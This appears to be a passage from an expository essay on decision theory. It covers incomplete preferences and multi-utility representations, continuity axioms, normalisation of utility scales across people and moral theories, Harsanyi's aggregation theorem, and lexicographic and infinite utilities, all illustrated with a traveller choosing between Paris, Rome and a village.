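G(p), which gives a chance p of Paris, has an expected value of p on both of the traveller's functions, while Rome is worth 0.4 on one and 0.7 on the other. She therefore strictly prefers Rome when p is at most 0.4 and strictly prefers the gamble when p is at least 0.7. At exactly 0.4 or 0.7, the two options tie on one function and the preferred option is better on the other. Between those values she has a preference gap, because the gamble is better on one function and Rome is better on the other. Sweetening G(0.5) to G(0.51) improves the gamble on both functions but doesn't close the gap.

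The same two functions determine how she compares any other lotteries over the three places. The table includes the two lotteries from the original calibration, X and Y. X gives Paris with probability 0.2, Rome with 0.5 and the village with 0.3, while Y gives Rome with 0.8 and the village with 0.2.

| Option | Expected utility if Rome is worth 0.4 | Expected utility if Rome is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
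| Rome | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| G(0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Rome with probability 0.9, otherwise the village | 0.36 | 0.63 |

When Rome had a utility of exactly 0.7, she preferred Y to X. Now she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, because X has higher utility on one function and Y has higher utility on the other. She still prefers Rome to both.

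Each comparison has to use the same utility function for both options. An overlap between the two options' intervals, which run from their lowest to their highest values, is therefore not enough to infer a gap in the preferences. In the last row, the interval for a 90% chance of Rome runs from 0.36 to 0.63, and most of it overlaps with Rome's. The traveller still clearly prefers Rome, because Rome has the higher value on every function.

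### The geometry of improvement

Exchanging one lottery for another shifts probability between outcomes. If the traveller exchanges G(0.4) for Rome, the probability of Paris falls by 0.4, that of Rome rises by 1 and that of the village falls by 0.6. We can write this shift as (−0.4, 1, −0.6).

Independence implies that her preference depends only on the shift, not on the lottery she starts from. Suppose the shift from M to L is the same as the shift from M′ to L′. Then ½L + ½M′ is the same lottery as ½L′ + ½M. If L ≿ M, independence gives ½L + ½M′ ≿ ½M + ½M′. Rewriting the left-hand side gives ½L′ + ½M ≿ ½M′ + ½M, and the converse direction of the axiom then gives L′ ≿ M′. A similar argument with unequal proportions shows that only the direction of the shift matters, not its size.

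A shift is an improvement if she regards the result as at least as good as what she had. Any positive multiple of an improvement is also an improvement and, by transitivity, one improvement followed by another is too. The improvements therefore form a *convex cone*. With three outcomes, we can picture it as a wedge of arrows starting from the same point.

The two edges of the traveller's wedge are exchanging G(0.4) for Rome and exchanging Rome for G(0.7). Every improvement is a combination of these two. For example, making both exchanges turns G(0.4) into G(0.7), which raises the chance of Paris.

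A utility function assigns each shift a number, the change in expected utility. The shifts for which this number is zero or more form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a straight line through the starting point, or of a plane if there are four outcomes. A function respects all the agent's weak preferences if its half-space contains her whole cone. By a standard theorem of convex geometry, for any shift outside a closed cone there is a half-space that contains the cone but not the shift. So whenever she does not regard L as at least as good as M, some function that respects all her weak preferences gives L a lower expected utility than M. The half-spaces that contain the cone therefore have exactly the cone in common, which is why the set of functions captures her preferences and a single function does not.

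If she has complete preferences and is not indifferent between everything, the cone is a half-space, and one function is enough. If her preferences are incomplete, the number of functions she needs depends on the cone's shape. Two are enough for any wedge, but with four outcomes the cone can be round, and then no finite set is enough. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds a similar cone from trades between finitely many alternatives, without using lotteries. That cone always has flat sides, so finitely many functions are enough.

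### How far the set is unique

Many sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Suppose we add a third function to the traveller's two, and it gives Rome 0.55. Her preferences don't change, because the new function is the average of the other two, and if L does at least as well as M on both of those, it also does at least as well on their average. If the third function gave Rome 0.3 instead, she would no longer prefer Rome to G(0.35).

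*Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) gives a version of the theorem's uniqueness clause. Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when we can build every function in either set, or approximate it as closely as we like, by multiplying functions from the other set by positive numbers, adding them together and adding constants. We can rescale each function separately, so the theorem does not determine how a unit on one compares with a unit on another.

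Neither of the traveller's two functions meets Aumann's conditions. The one that gives Rome 0.4 ties it with G(0.4), although she prefers Rome, and the other ties Rome with G(0.7), although she prefers the gamble. We can avoid these ties by replacing the two functions with all the functions that give Rome a value strictly between 0.4 and 0.7. Each of these respects her strict preferences, and together they still represent all her preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that such a set exists whenever the preferences have a multi-utility representation and at least one function that meets Aumann's conditions.

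### What continuity costs

*On continuity of incomplete preferences* compares four topological forms of continuity that are equivalent when preferences are complete and shows that this equivalence fails without completeness. Mixture continuity and the Archimedean property also stop being equivalent, and the traveller's preferences satisfy only mixture continuity.

She prefers Rome to G(0.4), and G(0.4) to the village. By the Archimedean property, Rome mixed with a small enough chance of the village should still be better than G(0.4). But with a 1% chance of the village, Rome's expected value falls to 0.396 on one function, which is below G(0.4), and to 0.693 on the other, which is above it, so she now has a gap between the two options. Any smaller chance also produces a gap. The added risk removes her preference without reversing it, and the village is only finitely worse than Rome on each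 function, so the gap does not mean that she regards the village as infinitely bad.

Suppose she satisfied both forms of continuity. As p falls from 1, where G(p) is Paris for certain, the gamble eventually stops being at least as good as Rome. Suppose the boundary is 0.7. By mixture continuity, G(0.7) is still at least as good as Rome. It cannot be strictly better, because by the Archimedean property a gamble with a slightly lower chance of Paris would then be better too. So she is indifferent between G(0.7) and Rome. Any gamble with a lower chance of Paris is worse than G(0.7) and so, by transitivity, worse than Rome. There is therefore no gap.

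Dubra (2011) proves the general result in *Continuity and completeness under risk*. If an agent satisfies transitivity and independence over lotteries with finitely many prizes, and prefers at least one lottery to another, then any two of mixture continuity, the Archimedean property and completeness imply the third. Dubra's Archimedean property is slightly stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because an agent who prefers L to M must still do so after L is mixed with a little of any third lottery, including one that she cannot compare with M.

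*Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2018) extends the result to infinitely many prizes. It also shows that under the weaker, original version, some gaps can survive, but only between lotteries that have no common superior and no common inferior. This condition rules out gaps in nearly every realistic case. For example, the student who could not rank law and music can easily imagine a career she would prefer to both.

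McCarthy and Mikkola call this an impossibility result. Both conditions express the idea that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another, and most people accept that idea far more readily than completeness. One could therefore use the two conditions as a new argument for completeness, or even against independence. Another option is to give up one of the two conditions.

The traveller loses very little by giving up one of the two conditions. If she keeps the Archimedean property instead of mixture continuity, she can prefer L to M only when every function gives L a strictly higher value. She then prefers Rome when p is below 0.4 but not at exactly 0.4, and she prefers the gamble only when p is above 0.7. The two conditions conflict over the endpoints of the interval, which would be a strange reason to conclude that there can be no interval.

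Mixture continuity has a different limitation when there are very many outcomes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas show that, together with transitivity and independence, it guarantees a multi-utility representation if the outcomes can be put in a list, even an endless one. If there are more outcomes than any list could contain, as with all sums of money between $0 and $1,000, some preferences satisfy all three conditions but have no such representation. This is because mixture continuity restricts the cone only along straight lines. In a space with that many dimensions, a cone can meet the restriction along every line and still not be an intersection of half-spaces.

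Their remedy is a condition they call *countable domination*, which requires a list of improvements such that every improvement is at most a finite multiple of one on the list. Dubra and colleagues instead strengthen continuity by requiring that preferences that hold along converging sequences of lotteries also hold in the limit. Leonetti requires the same for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes each, but he uses a much stricter notion of convergence, and his condition does not guarantee a representation when there are too many prizes to list. For example, sure payments of $10.10, $10.01, $10.001 and so on converge to a sure $10 under Dubra and colleagues' notion but not under Leonetti's, so his condition does not apply to such sequences.

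### Imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs

The traveller knows the chances, but her preferences have gaps because her tastes do not settle how good Rome is. An agent's preferences can also have gaps because she does not know the chances. In 1986 Truman Bewley proposed a model of this case, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable risks. The agent has one utility function but a set of probability functions. She weakly prefers one act to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every probability function in the set.

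Suppose someone's probabilities for drawing a black ball from an urn of unknown composition range from 0.4 to 0.6. She can bet €15 on black or take a lottery that pays €15 with a known probability p. She prefers the bet when p is at most 0.4 and the lottery when p is at least 0.6, and she has a preference gap between those values. This looks like the traveller's attitude to Rome, so a gap in one series of choices does not show whether beliefs or tastes are imprecise.

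*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella 2012) distinguishes between gaps in preferences due to unsettled beliefs and gaps due to unsettled tastes. It uses a standard framework in which an act assigns a lottery with known chances to each possible state of the world, so one choice can involve both known and unknown odds. In Bewley's model, an agent has several probability functions but only one utility function, so she can rank any two lotteries with known chances. If she instead has one probability function and several utility functions, gaps can appear even when all the chances are known. But she can always rank bets that offer the same two prizes on different events, provided that she prefers one prize to the other, because the better bet is the one that gives her the preferred prize on the more probable event. The paper shows that, given independence and continuity,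 an agent fits at least one of the two models exactly when her preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness.

In their urn experiments, Cettolin and Riedl looked for gaps in preference of Bewley's kind, since every option offered the same prize. Sets of probabilities cannot explain the gaps that others reported between gambles with exact odds. If both results are sound, a general theory has to allow for both imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed such a theory in 1995. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) gave two further sets of axioms, starting from strict preference, in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*. Riella (2015) derives the same kind of representation from weak preference in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*.

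In these theories, an agent evaluates acts using pairs of probability and utility functions. Suppose a ticket sends the traveller to Rome if the ball is black and to the village otherwise. If her probability for black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, Rome's utility ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, and every combination is admissible, the ticket's expected utility ranges from 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she knew that the chance of black was 0.5, the range would narrow to 0.20 to 0.35, but it would not disappear because Rome's utility would still vary.

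### A committee or a description

Hara and colleagues suggest thinking of an agent with a multi-utility representation as several "rational selves". Each self maximises the expected value of one utility function, and the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another only if every self rates it at least as good.

Suppose we change the voting rule so that one self's approval is enough. The traveller then weakly prefers Rome to G(0.5), because Rome is better if it is worth 0.7, and weakly prefers G(0.5) to Rome, because the gamble is better if Rome is worth 0.4. So she counts as indifferent between them. For the same reason, she counts as indifferent between Rome and G(0.6), although she prefers G(0.6) to G(0.5). Her preferences are complete, but her indifference is not transitive. The small-improvement argument left open this alternative to incompleteness, and the same two functions describe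 it just as well.

The uniqueness clause is a stronger reason not to take the committee literally. The traveller's preferences fit equally well with a committee of two, a committee of three with a compromise member who values Rome at 0.55, and a committee with a member for every value from 0.4 to 0.7. We therefore cannot infer from her preferences how many selves she has or what any of them wants. Her preferences do determine the cone of improvements, and with it the full set of functions that respect all her weak preferences, so Aryal identifies an agent's utility with that whole set rather than with any one function in it. Unless there is independent evidence of separate selves, the set of functions is best understood as a description of her preferences.

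Sometimes there is such evidence. Leonetti mentions public policy, where the functions can belong to actual people and an option counts as better only if it is at least as good for everyone. A car buyer may likewise be able to name separate criteria, such as price, safety and style. Leonetti also reads the set as representing an agent's doubts about her own future tastes, but doubt alone would not make her preferences incomplete. If the traveller thought it equally likely that she would come to value Rome at 0.4 or at 0.7, and could measure both tastes on a common scale, she could average them to value Rome at 0.55 and have complete preferences. Her doubts would make her preferences incomplete only if she lacked either the probabilities or the common scale.

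## What the zero and the unit of a utility scale mean

The traveller can average her two functions and value Rome at 0.55 only if a unit on one function is worth as much as a unit on the other. Both functions give Paris 1 and the village 0, but we chose those numbers for convenience. If we double every number on the second function, it gives Paris 2, Rome 1.4 and the village 0, and it ranks all lotteries as before. The average is now 1.5 for Paris, 0.9 for Rome and 0 for the village. Rome has moved from 0.55 to 0.6 of the way from the village to Paris, although the traveller's preferences have not changed.

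### One agent with one function

If an agent has complete preferences and u is her utility function, then au + b represents the same preferences for any positive number a and any number b. Because a lottery's probabilities add up to 1, a lottery L with expected utility EU(L) under u has expected utility a × EU(L) + b under au + b. Since a is positive, this change keeps all lotteries in the same order.

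No other function has expected values that represent the agent's preferences. Suppose she is indifferent between Rome and G(0.7), and let v be any function whose expected values represent her preferences. Then v(Rome) must equal 0.7 × v(Paris) + 0.3 × v(village). Once we have chosen numbers for Paris and the village, every other utility follows. If Paris gets 100 and the village 20, Rome gets 76.

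Rome's utility is 70% of Paris's on the original scale and 76% on the new one, so the statement that Rome is 70% as good as Paris is meaningless. But on both scales the step from the village to Rome is 7/3 as large as the step from Rome to Paris (0.7 against 0.3, and 56 against 24). Only ratios of differences are meaningful, and this one equals the odds of getting Paris rather than the village at which she would give up Rome for the gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, but if one rise is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

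Normalisation means fixing the zero and the unit of a utility function by a stated rule. For one agent with one utility function, this is only a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Several functions

Suppose Ann and Ben must choose together between two options. X gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben a utility of 3, and Z gives each of them 4. Ann prefers X and Ben prefers Z, however we rescale either utility function. A rule that ranks one option above another only when all the functions agree therefore needs no normalisation. A multi-utility representation uses this rule, so it works even though each function in the set has its own arbitrary scale.

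Other rules can select a different option when one person's utility function is rescaled. *Maximin* selects the option whose lowest number is highest, which is Z, because 4 is more than 3. If we multiply Ben's function by ten, which leaves his preferences unchanged, X becomes (10, 30) and Z becomes (4, 40), and maximin selects X. Adding the two numbers favours X before the rescaling, by 13 to 8, and Z after it, by 44 to 40.

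The effect of moving Ben's zero depends on the rule used to combine his utilities with Ann's. Adding 10 to both his numbers adds 10 to both sums, so their order stays the same, but it changes the maximin choice from Z to X. Multiplying Ann's number by Ben's gives 30 for X and 16 for Z. Rescaling Ben's function by ten multiplies both products by ten, so X stays ahead, but subtracting 2.5 from his original numbers changes the products to 5 and 6, which puts Z ahead.

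| Rule | Needs comparable units | Needs meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No | No |
| Sum | Yes | No |
| Product | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |

One person may also need to compare several utility functions, for example if she is unsure which moral theory is right. She might choose the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", weighting each theory's evaluation by her confidence in it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) shows how much her choice then depends on the units. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average wellbeing and total utilitarianism by the sum. If we match the two theories' units in worlds with one inhabitant, her choice will follow total utilitarianism on almost every real question, since our world has billions of people. It will almost always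 follow average utilitarianism if we instead match the units in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants. Her confidence in each theory hardly matters in either case.

### Range, variance and equal say

Suppose a town has one empty plot, and that Ann and Ben value its possible uses as follows:

| Use | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis court | 1 | 0 |
| Library | 0.05 | 1 |
| Pool | 0 | 1 |
| Leave it empty | 0 | 0 |

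The *range rule* makes the distance between best and worst the same for everyone, usually by setting each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0. Ann's and Ben's numbers already satisfy it, and the library wins with a total of 1.05, against 1 for the court. *Variance normalisation* instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread around their mean. Ann's standard deviation is about 0.43 and Ben's is 0.5, so the court wins with about 2.35, against about 2.12 for the library. Ben's utilities have the larger spread because they are split evenly between the two extremes, so this method gives them less weight than Ann's.

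Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule for moral theories, and Daniel Hausman has argued that it is the only way to compare strengths of preference between people. Amartya Sen objected that other rules treat people just as symmetrically. One could give everyone's worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1, which in effect equalises the distance from the worst option to the mean. Andrew Sepielli asked why one should not equalise the distance from the mean to the best option. These and two further rules give different results for the plot:

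| What counts as one unit | Ann's unit | Ben's unit | Court | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Best minus mean | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 2.07 |
| Mean minus worst | 0.26 | 0.50 | 3.81 | 2.19 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.50 | 2.35 | 2.12 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.26 | 0.50 | 3.81 | 2.19 |
| Average distance between two options | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 1.60 |

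Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such rules by whether they give each function an "equal say". They reject Sen's and Sepielli's examples because both rules change a function's influence when it is turned upside down. They think a function on which most options are good and a few are terrible should have as much influence as its reverse, on which most are bad and a few are excellent.

One way to make "equal say" precise is to measure how far a utility function is from the nearest constant function, since a function that gives every option the same utility has no influence on a choice. With four options, a person's four utilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If we use Euclidean distance, functions at equal distances have equal variances. If we add up the differences on each coordinate, they have equal average distances from the median, and if we count only the largest difference,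 they have equal ranges. The argument therefore also supports the range rule, for anyone who measures distance by the largest difference.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' second approach uses the idea of voting power. If power is the chance that a little extra weight on a function changes the decision, equal power requires equal average distances between two options. If power also includes how much better the new decision is on that function, equal power requires equal variances. They tentatively prefer equal variances because it is the only rule both approaches can support.

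One argument against the range rule uses the example of Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Under the range rule, the wrongness of the lie is as large as the whole distance between the utilitarian extremes, so she must not lie, even if her confidence in the absolute prohibition is only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation reduces this effect because it takes into account that most options are far from the utilitarian extremes.

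One might object that theories, unlike Ann and Ben, can't be treated unfairly. If more really is at stake on one theory than on another, the calculation should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. But someone could still use normalisation as a policy for dealing with disagreement rather than as a measurement. She might do so if there is no fact about how the theories compare, or to stop extreme theories in which she has almost no confidence from determining the whole result.

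### How the option set affects the result

If the town rules out leaving the plot empty, which was nobody's first choice, variance normalisation switches from the court to the library, by about 2.23 to 2.17. It also switches if the town lists the court twice, in two colours that nobody cares about. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes indifference to such cloned options among its tests for normalisation rules. The range rule passes this test because a copy cannot change anyone's best or worst option. But if the town adds a car park, which Ann values at 0 and Ben at −0.1, Ben's range grows to 1.1, the library's total falls to about 0.96, and the range rule switches to the court. The range rule also cannot normalise a utility function that has no upper or lower limit.

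People can exploit these rules by lying about their preferences. Under variance normalisation, Ben can win by pretending to care only about the library. If he reports 0 for the pool, his standard deviation falls to about 0.43 and the library beats the court by 2.43 to 2.35. An earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that lying can pay off under any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences, unless one utility function always determines the outcome.

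Normalising afresh for each choice can also produce cycles. Suppose someone has equal confidence in three theories. One ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. When only two options are available, each rule in the table above gives every theory the same utility difference between them, so she chooses the option that most of the theories prefer. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

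Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend normalising once, across all the choices the agent might face, with each weighted by the probability she would have given it before having any evidence. This also lets a choice about lying matter more on a Kantian theory than on a utilitarian one. The drawback is that nobody knows the full distribution of utilities over all possible choices. They reply that they are proposing a standard for correct decisions, not a method for making them.

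John Nash's solution to bargaining problems does not depend on units. It multiplies each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. If the plot stays empty without an agreement, the library scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and every other use scores 0. Nobody has to compare Ann's gains with Ben's, and adding or removing other options does not affect these scores. But the scores do depend on the zero, which is set by what happens without an agreement. If that is the car park, Ben gains 0.1 from the court and 1.1 from the library, so the court scores 0.1 and the library 0.055. Bargainers often know what will happen if talks fail, but it is much less clear what failing to agree would mean for two moral theories.

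### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Suppose the town can also toss a coin between the court and the library. With the empty plot as the fallback, the toss gives Ann an expected utility of 0.525 and Ben 0.5, so its Nash product is about 0.26, which is higher than that of either the court or the library. But independence implies that if the library is better than the court, it is also better than the coin toss. Ann and Ben each satisfy this axiom, but a planner who ranks options for them by the Nash product violates it, as does one who uses maximin.

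In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that weighted sums are the only way to avoid this while respecting unanimity. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
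3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *Pareto* condition.

It follows that a function of the form

w = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, with every weight aᵢ positive,

represents the overall ranking by its expected value, where u₁, …, uₙ are the individuals' utility functions.

The Pareto condition requires the planner to accept every exchange of lotteries that is at least as good for both Ann and Ben. The geometry of multi-utility representations then implies, as it did for the traveller's set, that the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's plus a constant, with no negative weights. The last part of the Pareto condition allows us to make both weights positive. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the Pareto condition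 holds only approximately, the overall ranking still comes close to a weighted sum.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A planner who gives Ann and Ben equal weight on the numbers above prefers the library, while one who gives Ann twice Ben's weight prefers the court, and both satisfy every condition. We can always make the weights equal by rescaling each person's utility, but this changes only how we write the function. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out, no such theorem could guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function had a meaning of its own. The range and variance rules are attempts to supply that meaning.

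In another argument, Harsanyi considered what someone would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. The equal chances give each person's utility equal weight. But she must first compare being Ann with a tennis court to being Ben with a library, so the argument assumes a way to compare their units of utility.

People have also questioned the conditions. If the planner regards the court and the library as equally good, independence requires her to regard a coin toss between them as just as good as either one. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. The theorem also assumes that people agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, the overall ranking cannot in general satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto condition.

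### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Harsanyi took his theorem to justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Sen, and later John Weymark, replied that the theorem concerns sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and does not show that these utilities measure wellbeing.

Suppose Ann and Ben both regard Rome as just as good as G(0.7), so Rome has a utility of 0.7 for each of them. Suppose also that, compared with the village, Rome adds only half as much to their wellbeing as Paris does, and that they rate Rome at 0.7 rather than 0.5 only because they are cautious about risking wellbeing. A planner can send both to Rome, or send one to Paris and the other to the village.

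| Plan | Total utility | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Both to Rome | 1.4 | 1 |
| One to Paris, one to the village | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner prefers to send both to Rome, while a planner who adds up wellbeing is indifferent. Harsanyi's formula therefore favours equality of wellbeing in this case, which is more typical of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Harsanyi never really answered the objection. He called Sen's proposal a "cumbersome camouflage operation" because he thought it meant acting as a utilitarian while refusing to use the name.

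Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that "wellbeing" had no precise quantitative meaning for him to get wrong. She compares the case to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice as long on each side, but not if it means twice the volume, and in ordinary usage the phrase can mean either. Similarly, people before the 1940s could say which lives were better without having fixed what makes one improvement twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi gave "wellbeing" a precise meaning and then proved that overall good is a weighted sum of wellbeing in that sense.

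Anyone who disagrees needs another way to measure differences in wellbeing, and Greaves considers three. If wellbeing is happiness, one could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, but this works only if there are finitely many. One could also measure the physical quantity in the brain that produces happiness, if there is a single one. Or one could divide a life into dimensions such as health and housing and look for a scale on which their contributions add up, but the value of one dimension often depends on the others.

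Her reply weakens the objection but also limits what Harsanyi can claim. If the word was indeterminate, the traditional utilitarian doctrine may have been neither true nor false, and he did not prove it. The disagreement is also substantive for someone who has an independent measure of wellbeing. With the numbers above, G(0.6) gives Ann and Ben each an expected wellbeing of 0.6, while Rome gives each of them 0.5. A planner who maximises expected total wellbeing would therefore make them both take the gamble, although Rome is better for each of them. She has to give up the Pareto condition to add up wellbeing on this scale.

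In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not accept that this feature settled the dispute.

### Adding up welfare without a single number

The dispute assumes that each person has one utility function. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) drops that assumption and starts with a single ranking of prospects, which are probabilities of being in various states of welfare. The same ranking applies to everyone, so it includes comparisons between people. The ranking need not satisfy completeness, continuity or independence.

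Three conditions related to Pareto and impartiality are enough to derive exactly one overall ranking from the ranking of prospects for an individual. For a fixed population, the overall ranking compares plans by averaging everybody's prospects and checking which average is better for an individual. Suppose one plan sends one person to Paris and another to the village, while a second plan sends both to Rome. The average prospect is G(0.5), an even chance of Paris or the village, under the first plan and Rome under the second. The two plans therefore compare in the same way as G(0.5) and Rome do for one person.

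Suppose the individual ranking is that of the traveller with incomplete preferences, for whom Rome is worth 0.4 on one utility function and 0.7 on the other. Her preferences leave Rome and G(0.5) unranked, so the two plans are also unranked. Sending both people to Rome gives a total of 0.8 on one function and 1.4 on the other, while sending one to Paris and one to the village gives 1 on both. More generally, McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the individual ranking satisfies independence, the overall ranking follows expected total utility, with vectors in place of single numbers.

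This version gets its equal weights by assuming comparisons between people. A companion paper, *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), generalises Harsanyi's weighted-sum theorem without that assumption.

### Fuzzy preferences on a precise scale

A planner might prefer to replace the traveller's range with one number. At 0.55, sending both people to Rome scores 1.1, which is more than 1, so the planner would choose it. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, rejects the following argument for doing this. Many economists measure people's welfare by their preferences, but these are often unstable or inconsistent. A popular remedy is to "purify" them by working out the consistent preferences a person ought to have and using those as the measure. If expected utility theory is the correct theory of rationality, people ought to have precise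 preferences, so it seems right to measure their welfare on a precise scale.

Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to make their preferences precise. But there may be several equally rational ways to do so, and the theory and a person's existing desires may not favour any of them. Someone looking for a home might choose a small flat with a short commute one day and a large flat near the countryside the next. The theory requires her to settle on a ranking, but not on any particular one. Until she does, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her. Even afterwards, if she picked a ranking arbitrarily to make her choices consistent, her underlying desires may be as vague as before, and her welfare may still be indeterminate.

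Expected utility theory likewise requires the traveller to give Rome a single value, but any value from 0.4 to 0.7 might fit what she wants. A value below 0.5 favours sending one person to Paris and the other to the village, and a value above 0.5 favours sending both to Rome. A planner who uses 0.55 has therefore chosen Rome for them. Thoma suspects this happens in practice, because economists who study how to steer consumers' choices tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option. She sees two honest alternatives. Economists can use measures that leave some comparisons open, such as a framework by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that ranks options only where a person's choices are consistent across contexts. Or they can use values other than the person's own to settle the number, provided they say so and allow democratic control over the choice.

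## Absolute priorities and infinite values

An agent can rank every pair of lotteries and still have no single utility function. Suppose she cares about two values, and any gain in the first outweighs every gain in the second. We can give each outcome a pair of numbers, one for each value, and rank the pairs by the first number, using the second only to break ties. This is called *lexical priority*, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter, then by their second. For example, the outcomes A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 0) rank in that order, from best to worst.

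Suppose an agent ranks options by their expected first value and uses their expected second value only to break ties. Option A has values of 1 and 0, B has 0 and 1, and C has 0 and 0, so she prefers A to B and B to C. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has expected values of p and 0. She prefers the gamble to B if p is above 0, and prefers B if p is 0. Because no probability makes her indifferent, her preferences violate continuity. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, B would need a utility above 0 but below every positive number, and no such real number exists.

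### Lists of utilities

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that the remaining axioms (completeness, transitivity and the two-way form of independence) still produce utilities, but each outcome gets a list of numbers. Nakamura credits him with the first lexicographic extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there are functions u₁, u₂, … such that she prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected value on the first function where their expected values differ. The list can be infinitely long, but if there are only n outcomes, it needs at most n − 1 numbers.

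The list comes from sorting improvements by size. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives Hausner's theorem by grouping improvements from one option to another into classes and ranking the classes. Roughly, two improvements belong to the same class if a small enough chance of either is worth less than the other for certain. The step from C to A is in a higher class than the step from C to B, because no chance of the first, however small, is worth less than the second for certain. Within a class, continuity holds, so we can measure improvements in the usual way.

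An agent's preferences determine the later numbers less fully than they determine an ordinary utility. If we add five times the first number to the second, A becomes (1, 5), and B and C stay the same. No preference changes, because the second number matters only when two lotteries tie on the first, and then we have added the same amount to both. The preferences therefore don't determine how much of the lower value A contains.

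We can also write such a list as a single *hyperreal number*. The hyperreals obey the usual rules of arithmetic but include infinite numbers, which are greater than every real number, and infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. If A has utility ω, an infinite number, B has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then a gamble with a chance p of A and otherwise C is worth pω, which is more than 1 for every positive real p. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* treats lexical lists and hyperreal numbers as two ways of representing preferences that violate continuity. In simple cases like this one, they differ only in notation.

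If we drop completeness too, the agent has a set of lists, and L ≿ M exactly when every list ranks L at least as high as M. Suppose the traveller with incomplete preferences puts her safety first and otherwise compares holidays as before. If Rome and G(0.5) are equally safe, she still cannot rank them, but if either becomes even slightly safer, she prefers it. With finitely many outcomes, such a set of lists exists for any agent who satisfies transitivity and two-way independence and regards every lottery as at least as good as itself, whichever form of continuity she violates.

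### The cost of absolute priority

If an agent gives one value absolute priority over another, the lower value affects her choices only when her options tie exactly on the higher one, which rarely happens under uncertainty. Suppose she ranks A absolutely above B, and B above C. She would prefer a gamble that gives A with probability 0.500001 and C otherwise to an even chance of A or B. She would accept an almost 50% chance of getting C instead of B for an extra one-in-a-million chance of A. If A is survival, she wouldn't cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and she would spend everything she owned to lower her risk of death by one in a trillion.

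Absolute moral prohibitions have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how we should evaluate an action that carries a tiny risk of killing an innocent person, if killing an innocent person is always wrong. One answer is that the prohibition applies only to risks above some threshold, say one in a million. But suppose a single car journey has a 0.6-in-a-million risk of killing someone. Each journey is then permissible, but a plan to make two is not, so what the driver may do depends on whether we count her journeys separately or together.

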